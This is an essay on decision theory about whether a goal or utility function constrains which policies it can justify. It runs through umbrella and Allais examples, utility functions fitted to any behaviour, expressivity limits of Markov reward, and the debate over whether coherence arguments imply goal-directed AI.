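# Whether a single optimisation objective constrains the policies it can justify

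## What it takes for a goal to justify a policy

People usually defend a policy by naming a goal that it serves. A government sets a minimum wage to reduce poverty, and a walker carries an umbrella to stay dry. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs, treats such a goal as an objective, meaning a criterion that ranks outcomes. The standard example is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Biologists use fitness, a measure of expected reproductive success, though they have several such measures, which can disagree. An objective constrains policy when it rules some policies out. It is often hard to establish whether a particular objective does so, because opponents defend contrary policies by appeal to the same goal, and because a theorist who is free to choose the goal after seeing the behaviour can make almost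 any behaviour look like the pursuit of some goal.

In *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone whose moral principles call for providing laptops to everyone. With a million dollars, this person could buy one gem-studded laptop for personal use or ship 5,000 of the cheap laptops that the One Laptop per Child project designed for schoolchildren. The principle favours shipping the 5,000, but Yudkowsky thinks people have a knack for arguing that "practically any goal implies practically any action". His extreme example is the Inquisitor who derives the burning of heretics from God's infinite love. He conjectures, without offering data, that people inherited this knack from ancestral politics, in which those who argued most persuasively that the good of the tribe required a rival's death were the ones who left descendants.

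Yudkowsky then asks the harder question of whether anyone could prove that Robert Mugabe, who was president of Zimbabwe at the time, would resign if he cared only for the good of the country. A critic can argue that resignation follows from this goal, and Mugabe can argue that it does not. If people can use any goal to justify any policy, the critic's argument seems no more reliable than Mugabe's.

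Mugabe later argued for staying in office and then for leaving it, within a single year. In February 2017, shortly before his 93rd birthday, he told state media that most people saw no acceptable successor and that he would not turn them down, according to Africanews' *Mugabe says he won't turn down the people's plea to remain president* (2017). In November the army seized control and parliament began impeachment proceedings. In his resignation letter, printed in the South African newspaper The Citizen as *Full text Robert Mugabe's resignation letter* (2017), he cited "my concern for the welfare of the people of Zimbabwe" and a wish for a peaceful transfer of power that would support stability. In July 2026 his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed a constitutional amendment that lengthens presidential terms from five years to seven and keeps him in office until 2030. The ruling party had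 called the extension necessary for continuity and stability, according to *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026), a Human Rights Watch report on allAfrica.

Stability has been given as a reason for one president to leave and for another to stay. The statements alone do not prove that anyone was insincere, though the timing makes that a good guess in Mugabe's case. By late November 2017 the likely results of clinging to office had changed, and an honest patriot might also have changed course.

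### Utilities, probabilities and options

A goal justifies a policy only with the help of other premises, which decision theorists have a standard way of writing down. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise; a single action is the simplest case. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives a reason to evaluate policies rather than individual actions. An agent may be unable to perform an action, or even to try, and Pollock argues that this produces counterexamples to classical decision theory when it is applied directly to ordinary actions. His remedy is equivalent to applying the classical theory to conditional policies.

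Call the set of available policies *A*. States are the things outside the agent's control that affect the result, such as the weather, and each policy combined with each state yields an outcome. The utility function *U* gives every outcome a number. The agent's beliefs enter as a probability function *P* over the states. The expected utility of a policy *a* is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

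EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(outcome of *a* in state *s*), summing over all states *s*.

An objective endorses a policy if, given the stated beliefs and options, no available policy does better by that objective. For expected utility, the endorsed policies form the set

E(*U*, *P*, *A*) = { *a* in *A* : EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*b*) for every *b* in *A* }.

The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* uses the same inequality as the condition for a rational choice. The inequality requires "at least" rather than "greater than", so several policies can tie and all belong to the set.

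The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A walker must decide whether to bring an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so maximising expected value justifies taking it. The table shows this case and three variations, each of which changes only one of the three components.

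| Case | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | Wear raincoat | Endorsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 4 | not available | take umbrella |
| Change *U*: encumbered 4, wet 2, free and dry 8 | 4 | 4.4 | not available | leave umbrella |
| Change *P*: probability of rain 0.4 | 5 | 6 | not available | leave umbrella |
| Change *A*: add a raincoat, worth 7 in any weather | 5 | 4 | 7 | wear raincoat |

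The change of utilities, which also comes from the encyclopedia, is the most instructive of the three. Both utility functions rank the outcomes identically: free and dry is best, encumbered and dry comes next, wet is worst. They differ in the spacing. In the starting case the encumbered walk lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds one half. Under the new numbers the encumbered walk lies only a third of the way up, and the chance of rain must exceed two thirds. A probability of 0.6 falls between those thresholds. Someone who announces the goal of staying dry, and of keeping both hands free if possible, has therefore not yet said enough to settle whether to carry an umbrella. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never alters the verdict, so those differences do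 not count.)

Disputes over public policy are often about *P*. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used the example of the minimum wage, where he thought supporters and opponents shared the objective of a living wage for all. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would raise wages without an offsetting loss of jobs, while opponents predicted that the lost jobs would outweigh the gains and increase poverty. Friedman judged that most disagreement about economic policy among disinterested Western citizens came from such differences in prediction. He called this a factual judgement that evidence might overturn, and he did not test it. The example still shows how two honest people can reach opposite policies from the same goal without either making a logical error.

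The policy a goal endorses also depends on which probabilities *P* contains. They may be the agent's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, or objective chances; the formula works with any of them. If Mugabe sincerely believed that every successor would ruin the country, staying was the endorsed policy relative to his beliefs, though it may have been a terrible one relative to the evidence. A critic who says that the good of Zimbabwe required him to go is presumably using the evidence, while a defender who says that he acted for the good of Zimbabwe may be using his beliefs, so the two may be arguing about different questions.

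A further component is the rule that combines utilities and probabilities into a value for each option, which is easy to overlook because the formula has it built in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, calls this rule an "aggregation norm" and lists it beside the utility and probability functions. Decision theorists disagree about its details, and Newcomb's problem shows that the disagreement can affect what an agent should do. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent also to take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists weight outcomes by their probability given the choice. If both predictions were equally likely beforehand, taking only the closed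 box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both boxes has one of $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in place or absent, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. The two camps recommend different acts even though they agree about the goal and the predictor's record. In the umbrella case, the two rules give the same answer because the walker's choice carries no information about the weather.

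Writing out the components shows that the goal in the laptop example is much more definite than the goal in the Mugabe example. Let *U* be the number of people who receive a laptop. The jewelled machine scores 1. If the shipment of 5,000 arrives with probability *q* and is otherwise lost, its expected score is 5,000 × *q*, which is greater than 1 unless *q* is 0.0002 or less. Anyone defending the jewelled laptop must either hold an absurd belief about shipping or abandon the stated objective. The good of Zimbabwe includes income, health, peace and liberty, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. The effects of a resignation are uncertain, and the options include naming a successor or calling an early election. A proof that Mugabe should resign would need to cover every reasonable way of weighing the goods, predicting the effects and specifying the options. Such a proof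 would be hard but possible in principle, because the vagueness of the goal would not matter if resignation came out best in every case.

### Three different questions

The question "Can this goal justify any policy?" may be about which policies the goal justifies, which ones a theorist could make it justify, or which ones people will claim it justifies. The answers can differ widely, as a slightly longer version of the umbrella case shows.

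Suppose the walker hears a forecast before leaving, and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time on both wet and dry days. There are now four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only when the forecast is for rain, or take it only when the forecast is for dry weather. With the starting utilities and a 0.6 probability of rain, these policies score 5, 4, 6 and 3 respectively. Arithmetic therefore settles which policies the fully specified objective justifies. Here it justifies only following the forecast, though it would have justified two policies if they had tied for the highest score.

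To rationalise a policy, in the formal sense, is to find an objective or beliefs under which that policy is optimal. This implies nothing about anyone's motives. Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is dry scores 6, more than any alternative, if the walker believes that the forecaster is wrong 80 per cent of the time. It is also optimal for a walker who trusts the forecaster and enjoys getting soaked. If a wet walk is worth 10, a walk with the umbrella 5 and a dry walk with free hands 0, the policy scores 7, ahead of 6 for never carrying the umbrella. This excluded policy can therefore be rationalised if *U* or *P* is left open. That does not show that the original objective permitted it, because it scored lowest of the four policies under the original objective and beliefs.

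Which policies people will in fact defend in the goal's name is a further question, one for psychology and politics, and it has no formula. The policies people defend need not match the ones a theorist could rationalise. Hardly anyone would defend the reversed umbrella policy, although a suitable utility function makes it optimal. A person might, however, defend the jewelled laptop as a contribution to laptops for everyone, although the objective as stated excludes it. Motivated justification here means arguing from an accepted goal to a policy that one favours on other grounds, and psychologists have studied it experimentally. Friedman thought that in economics both laymen and experts were tempted to shape their predictions to suit the policies they already preferred. On paper, a false prediction adopted for convenience looks the same as an honest mistake about *P*.

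Yudkowsky's remark about any goal and any action concerns this last question. It is a claim about how people argue. If it is true, a persuasive argument from a goal to a policy is weak evidence that the goal justifies the policy, since people could have argued just as persuasively for something else. Even if it is wholly true, it does not follow that goals justify everything. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a case in which the criterion is known and no human interest can distort the result, and he proposes natural selection. He concedes that selection does not actually maximise fitness, but argues that political loyalty and kindness play no part in its products, so people can compare those products with what they expected. In laboratory experiments on beetles, for example, selection among groups led to cannibalism, not to the restrained breeding that one biologist's theory had suggested. Such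 a comparison can expose bad reasoning about one criterion, but it cannot show what the good of a country requires, and Yudkowsky offers it only as practice for harder cases.

### Why a criterion that permits everything is empty

If every outcome in the umbrella case has the same utility, all four policies are optimal, and the objective gives a walker no guidance about which to choose. A principle from the philosophy of action explains why this is a defect. As Fix formulates it in *The Error Condition*, a principle can be normative for someone's action only if that person can err with respect to it. This is the counterpart of the better-known requirement that "ought" implies "can". An instruction of the form "do A or do not do A" fails the test because a person complies with it whatever they do.

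Philosophers disagree about what "can err" means. Christine Korsgaard holds that imperatives address beings who may or may not follow them, which suggests that the agent must be able to disobey. Douglas Lavin objects that a perfectly rational agent, who always acts correctly, would then be subject to no principles. He requires only that some kind of action would count as a violation if the agent did it. Fix rejects both readings because they treat error as something an agent does rather than as a failure in exercising a capacity. The dispute does not matter for an objective that permits everything, which fails even Lavin's undemanding requirement because no action would violate it.

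An objective may, however, place no constraint on policy in one situation and a strict constraint in another. Counting laptops gives no reason to prefer one umbrella policy to another, but it still rules out the jewelled machine. An objective can fairly be called empty only if it rules out nothing in any situation to which its defenders apply it.

The same permissiveness makes a criterion useless for prediction. Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority: the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. Popper came to see this ability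 to fit every case as a weakness, though the theories' admirers counted it as a strength, because a theory that fits whatever happens gives no reason to expect one thing over another. He contrasted these theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, so astronomers could have refuted it by finding no displacement.

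The explanation "He was maximising some utility function" fits both of Popper's men as easily as Adler's account does. An observer who knows only that a walker maximises some utility function, under some beliefs, cannot predict whether the walker will carry an umbrella. Specifying *U*, *P* and *A* allows a prediction, which could turn out to be wrong. Friedman compared the purely logical part of an economic theory to a filing system, which organises facts without asserting any. The expected-utility formula with its terms left blank is useful in much the same way, because two people who disagree about the minimum wage can use it to locate their disagreement. To predict how either policy would affect wages and employment, they need hypotheses about the labour market that the facts could contradict.

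## Choosing the utility function to fit the behaviour

The walker who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is dry acts optimally if the utility function favours getting soaked. A theorist can make any policy optimal in this way, with a utility function that takes one line to write. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used such a function to argue that even a highly intelligent machine need not pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Grace (2021) disputes his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she illustrates it with a creature that only twitches on the ground.

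### A utility function for any policy

Let a history *h* be everything that has happened up to some moment, including what the agent saw and did, and let π be the policy to rationalise. Define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise,

and add up these scores over the steps of the agent's life.

The proof that π is optimal is short. Suppose the agent's life lasts *T* steps. No policy can score more than 1 at any step, so none can total more than *T*. The policy π scores 1 at every step and totals *T*, however the world responds, so it is optimal under any beliefs *P*. A policy that has some chance of departing from π will score 0 when it does, and its expected total is below *T*. So π is not merely tied for first place. It beats every policy that might behave differently. (If life has no last step, the theorist can multiply the score at step *t* by γ to the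 power *t*, for some γ between 0 and 1, and the same argument goes through.)

Imagine a robot that twitches its left leg, then its right, then its right again, then its left. Under Shah's function it has scored 4 out of 4. Another utility function might give one point for every twitch the robot makes in its lifetime. Someone who had seen only those four twitches could not tell which function fitted better, but the two favour different actions when the battery runs low. Under the second function, the robot should find a charger so that it can keep twitching. Under Shah's, it should find one only if it was going to do so anyway.

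The proof assumed that the robot's actions do not affect how long it lasts. If the third twitch throws the robot off a table and breaks it, the robot finishes with 3 points. If it had held still at the third step, it would have missed one point but might then have twitched for ten more steps, for a total of 12. The theorist can repair the function by awarding nothing after the first departure from π. Holding still then leaves the robot with 2 points, so the third twitch is optimal again.

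A constant utility function is even simpler, but it is again the empty objective, under which every policy is optimal. Shah's function rules out every policy except π, so it would have been as strict as an objective can be if someone had committed to it beforehand. But the theorist can write it down only by copying the policy, and copying a different policy gives a different function that is equally justified. The claim that "this agent maximises some utility function" therefore excludes no behaviour, even though each function of this kind excludes almost all behaviour.

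### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms restrict

This may seem to conflict with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives utility functions from what look like substantial principles of rationality. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms and illustrates them with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate.

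Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, also likes *A* at least as much as *C*. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a gamble between an apple and chocolate to the same gamble with a banana in place of the apple. Continuity requires that, if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana but would accept no risk of death, however small, to exchange the banana for the apple violates continuity.

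Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them, meaning that the agent likes lottery *A* at least as much as lottery *B* exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high for *A*. The function is unique apart from harmless changes of scale and starting point, as in the umbrella example.

Once the outcomes are fixed, the theorem rules out some combinations of choices. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1, chocolate has a utility of 0, and a person is indifferent between a banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise. The banana then has a utility of 0.7, and these three values determine the person's other choices among lotteries over the three foods. For example, a 90 per cent chance of the banana, with chocolate otherwise, is worth 0.63, and a 60 per cent chance of the apple is worth 0.6, so the person must prefer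 the banana lottery. If they choose the apple lottery but are still indifferent between the banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple, no utility function over the three foods fits their choices.

The axioms leave open which of the three foods the person likes best, how strongly they prefer one to another, and what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories and nothing happens by chance, independence and continuity impose no constraint, and the other two axioms require only that the histories be ranked. An observer who watches an agent from beginning to end sees which of the possible histories it realises, and can always rank that one highest. Shah's function therefore satisfies all four axioms.

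### The money pump, and a way out of it

The usual argument for transitivity is that anyone who violates it will lose money. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The trader now has an apple again and three pennies fewer, and a dealer can repeat the cycle until the money runs out. No utility function over fruit fits these preferences, because the apple would have to be worth more than the banana, the banana more than the cherry, and the cherry more than the apple.

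Now suppose the trader has preferences over four whole histories: keeping the apple, stopping at the cherry, stopping at the banana, or completing the circle. A utility of 1 for completing the circle and 0 for the rest is consistent, and a trader with that utility function who completes the circle has paid three pence for the history they prefer. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller if they wanted to see Paris and come back. If the dealer takes the trader round the circle a thousand times, a utility function that favours a thousand circuits fits that behaviour too.

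The money pump argument can again rule out circling when utility may depend only on certain features of a history. Two policies that give the same probabilities for those features have the same expected utility under every permitted function. If the only feature is the fruit that the trader holds at the end, circling and keeping the apple therefore tie. If utility also depends on the trader's final cash and must rise with it, keeping the apple is better under every permitted function. This requirement also excludes the constant function, which would make every policy optimal.

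The same restriction can rule out the robot's twitching. Suppose utility may depend only on where the objects in a room are at the end of the day, and the robot's twitches move nothing. Twitching all day is then optimal only if lying still is too. If the robot could move the objects into an arrangement with higher utility, twitching is not optimal. How much behaviour an objective rules out therefore depends heavily on who may choose the features that utility may depend on, and on what grounds.

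### Rewards that depend only on the present

The most exact results about restricted objectives come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. A policy in this setting usually assigns one action to each state. A Markov reward function *R* assigns a number to the latest step, which may include the state, the action and the state that follows, and ignores everything earlier. The value of a policy is the expected total

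V(π) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

An objective that ignores the past can still be fitted to a single policy that also ignores it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) does this with a reward of +1 when the action matches the desired policy and −1 when it does not. This is Shah's construction with the state in place of the history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) accordingly calls the problem "rather trivial" when the task is a single policy of this kind.

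Choosing the rewards cannot always make a behaviour uniquely optimal if it depends on something the state leaves out. Suppose the robot has only one state and alternates between left and right twitches. If one twitch has a higher reward, making that twitch every time is better. Alternating is optimal only when the rewards are equal, and then every other sequence of twitches is optimal too.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether rewards could express three richer kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies, and orderings of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must give each of them the highest possible value from the starting state and give every other policy a lower value. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function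 can express in certain environments.

Their central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. A courier who goes back and forth across a river makes it concrete. The courier may go south by bridge and north by ferry, or the other way round, but may not use one route in both directions. Either route reaches the far bank, so the choice does not affect how often the courier departs from each side. The value of a policy is therefore one quantity that depends only on the southward route plus another that depends only on the northward route. Naming the southward route first, it follows that

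V(bridge, ferry) + V(ferry, bridge) = V(bridge, bridge) + V(ferry, ferry).

If both policies on the left are optimal, the two on the right have the same total, and since neither can exceed the optimum, both must be optimal too. So any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the forbidden ones optimal. Abel and colleagues showed that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help. A reward that depended on the previous crossing would solve the problem by giving 1 whenever the courier switches routes.

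Skalse and Abate's general rule is that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state has a list of approved actions and the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from these lists. Given the lists, a reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, for any Markov reward, all optimal policies have the same value for each action in each state, so the approved actions are those with the highest value in that state.

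No Markov reward can capture the instruction "always go in the same direction". On a three-by-three grid where a walk may start on any square, the acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal on every square. Any of the 262,144 ways of assigning a direction to each of the nine squares is then optimal too, including those that go north from one square and east from the next. A Markov reward also cannot make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because a mixture of actions is optimal only if each action in it is.

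The rule excludes a great deal even in tiny environments. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies that assign one action to each state, and these form 3,240 pairs. If every state can be a starting point, then for a pair to be the only optimal policies among the 81, the two must differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs.

Abel and colleagues measured how often no Markov reward can express a randomly generated set of acceptable policies. For each data point they tested 200 random sets, using a polynomial-time algorithm that reports failure when no such reward exists. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied each of these settings, as well as the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every condition, some sets could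 not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. More sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies only had to be near-optimal and better than all the others.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a program on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The usual reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. They instead designed a reward to fit two very cautious policies, which steer at right angles to the intended route when next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. The program quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward, while the usual reward led to slightly different behaviour. Both rewards could be described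 as "reach the goal and avoid the fire", but they justify different policies.

An objective excludes more policies when it has to cover several environments. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds with the same two rooms and the same two buttons. In the first world, button A keeps the agent in its current room and button B moves it to the other room. In the second world, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is to press A in room 1 and B in room 2. In the first world, this takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward for being in room 1 expresses the task. In the second, it takes the agent to room 2 and keeps it there, so the reward has to favour room 2. No single reward that depends only on the room works in both worlds. If the reward may also depend on the button, the designer can use the copying construction again and reward the required presses.

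### How much freedom restores the fit

Bowling and colleagues identified what preferences must satisfy, beyond the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, for a Markov reward to represent them. They considered preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the four axioms are enough, because the reward for each step can be the change in the history's utility at that step. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same experience before two possible continuations may leave the difference in utility between them unchanged or shrink it by a factor that depends on the experience, but may not reverse it. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward with such a discount can represent those preferences, and they formalised the theorem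 in the proof assistant Lean.

The courier's preferences violate the fifth axiom. The courier prefers to return by ferry after crossing by bridge, and by bridge after crossing by ferry, so the earlier crossing reverses the preference between the same two continuations. These preferences are still rational by the original four axioms.

Skalse and Abate's main results concern tasks that people might want to set. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning program will seldom find the best policy in a complex environment. A task that balances several rewards can be expressed as a single Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out giving one reward absolute priority over another or maximising whichever reward is lowest. A Markov reward also cannot express any of the standard risk-averse versions of an existing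 reward, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. In any one environment, some reward expresses the instruction "always be able to return to the start", because a designer can work out which states allow a return, but no single reward expresses it in every environment.

A more permissive form of objective removes these exclusions again. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, allowed several rewards at once, each with a minimum, and counted a policy as acceptable if it met all the minimums. Two rewards are enough for the courier. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each ferry crossing adds 1 to the first total and subtracts 1 from the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8. Always taking the bridge totals 0 on both and fails the first minimum. Always taking the ferry totals 10 and −10 and fails the second. Each of the two mixed policies totals about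 5 and −5 and meets both. Miura proved that enough rewards and minimums can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy leads to the same pattern of visits and actions as an unacceptable one. The designer never needs more rewards than there are policies to exclude, and in the worst case each reward and its minimum rule out only one policy.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the study of goals to the study of languages. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning in isolation, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it represents. We can then ask which preferences a given format for goals can express. A format that can express every preference is convenient for a designer, but knowing that an agent's goal has that format does not help an observer narrow down what the agent might do.

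### The dispute over coherence

Shah's construction became controversial because of an argument about advanced AI. In Grace's account, an agent does best by its own standards if it assigns consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximises their expected sum. Writers on AI call arguments of this type, including the money pump, coherence arguments. Some people concluded from them that advanced AI would be goal-directed, meaning it would reliably make certain favoured outcomes more likely, and that this would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours. Shah replied that the twitching robot also maximises expected utility but threatens no one. If all behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility and only some of it is dangerous, then fitting that description does not imply danger.

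That reply is logically sound, and some defenders of coherence arguments accept it. They make the narrower claim that if an agent already has goals, expected utility is the right way to model how it pursues them. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to this claim, because the claim applies only to agents that are already assumed to have goals.

Grace herself objects that Shah considers only what is logically possible. Coherence might make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also distinguishes between behaving in a way an observer can describe as coherent and actually having coherent preferences. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for limiting the membership to evenings. Some utility function makes that sequence optimal. But suppose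 the program is actually driven by preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, with weights that shift from one comparison to the next. It now pays $6 for a membership whose only extra is morning classes its user can't attend. By its own standards it has wasted a dollar a week, which gives the program, its makers or its competitors a reason to act.

Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Since inconsistency wastes effort, she thinks the corrected agent will usually pursue its aims more forcefully. This is a guess, and she does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The pressure towards coherence may be weak, since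 humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

Grace's case depends on the agent having internal preferences that are distinct from what it does. She compares two parked cars, one holding a contented couple and the other a couple who cannot agree where to go. The second will probably drive off once the argument ends. The comparison works because everyone already knows what it is for a person to want something. It is much less clear which of an unfamiliar machine's internal mechanisms count as preferences. Grace suggests in a note that the answer may depend on whether a mechanism tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A sceptic can object that this again defines preferences by behaviour, and that a suitable utility function will also fit behaviour across a range of circumstances.

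I think the sceptic is only half right.

Psychologists have a behavioural test for goals that an animal can fail. As Abel and Ho describe it, an experimenter trains a rat to find water in a maze and then moves the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there has only a habit. Shah's function can fit either rat's behaviour once the experiment is over, but it doesn't predict which result will occur. The hypothesis that the rat wants water predicts that it will soon stop going to the old place, and the experimenter can state that hypothesis before moving the water.

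Another proposal is to call a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximiser. This excludes the twitching robot, because "it will twitch again" is a far shorter prediction than one derived from a utility function over histories. It also makes goal-directedness depend partly on the observer. Someone who knows nothing about lifts may predict one best by supposing that it wants to collect passengers, but this doesn't give them a reason to think the lift is dangerous.

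A more recent reply to Shah is based on training. Developers commonly train AI systems by scoring the results of their actions, and a system that repeatedly trades in a circle, paying a penny each time, will score badly. Training should therefore remove a preference for circular trades, even if that preference is consistent when defined over histories. Shah's defenders answer that this concedes his point, because the argument now depends on the premise that training makes AI systems care about outcomes, which no coherence theorem establishes. They can accept that the premise is often true.

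Unlike the theorem alone, training gives a reason to expect some policies and not others. If the score counts pennies, one can predict that the fruit trader will learn to keep the apple. But the theorist can still use the copying construction to write a new function that gives 1 for each refusal the trained trader makes, and this function fits the trader's record as well as a liking for money does. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to offer the trader a deal it had never met, such as a penny to take the cherry and come back to the apple. If the trader likes money, it should accept, but the copied function gives no prediction until the trader has answered.

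## Redescribing the outcomes

The fruit trader's circular swaps became consistent once completing the circle counted as an outcome of its own. This changed the outcome description, which is the choice of which differences between results make them different outcomes. A circuit of pointless trades is odd to want, but sensible people do care about some of the distinctions that theorists have introduced in this way, such as whether they would have only themselves to blame.

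### The Allais choices

The best-known case is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The sums vary between accounts; Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses one and five million dollars. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and someone will draw one. A person chooses first between the sure million and the mixed gamble, and then, separately, between the two tickets.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
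|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $5m | $0 | $1m |
| One-million ticket | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Five-million ticket | $5m | $0 | $0 |

Most people choose the sure million over the mixed gamble, and the five-million ticket over the one-million ticket. The mixed gamble carries a small risk of getting nothing when they could have had a million for certain. Both tickets will probably pay nothing, so a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

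No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Since the scale is arbitrary, let $0 have a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and call the utility of $5 million *v*. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble requires

1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × *v* + 0.01 × 0, so *v* < 1.1.

Preferring the five-million ticket to the one-million ticket requires

0.10 × *v* > 0.11 × 1, so *v* > 1.1.

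The table shows where the conflict comes from. The two pairs of options differ only on balls 12 to 100. On those balls, both options in the first pair pay $1 million and both options in the second pay nothing. Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, changing a result that two options share should not change anyone's preference between them.

Allais offered the choices as an argument about "the rational man", as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*, and did not mean to expose a common mistake. The choices therefore challenge the theory, not just the people who violate it.

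The defence is to deny that the two zeros on ball 11 are the same outcome. Someone who took the mixed gamble and drew ball 11 leaves with nothing after passing up a sure million. Someone who took the five-million ticket leaves with nothing, as they probably would have done anyway. Give the first of these results its own utility, *r*. The sure million now beats the mixed gamble if

1 > 0.89 + 0.10*v* + 0.01*r*,

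and the condition on the tickets is still *v* > 1.1. If *v* is 1.5 and *r* is −5, the mixed gamble is worth 0.99, less than the sure million, while the five-million ticket is worth 0.15 against 0.11. Both popular choices maximise expected utility.

This redescribed theory still excludes something. Suppose the same person could exchange a sure million for 10 chances in 11 of winning $5 million and one chance of nothing. Losing would again mean leaving with nothing after passing up a sure million, so it has utility *r*. Subtracting 0.89 from both sides of the inequality above and dividing by 0.11 gives

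1 > (10/11)*v* + (1/11)*r*.

Anyone who refuses the mixed gamble but accepts this exchange therefore violates expected utility even under the new description, whatever *v* and *r* are. A theorist could then separate "nothing, after taking a 1 per cent risk" from "nothing, after taking a 9 per cent risk", and continue until no two choices shared an outcome.

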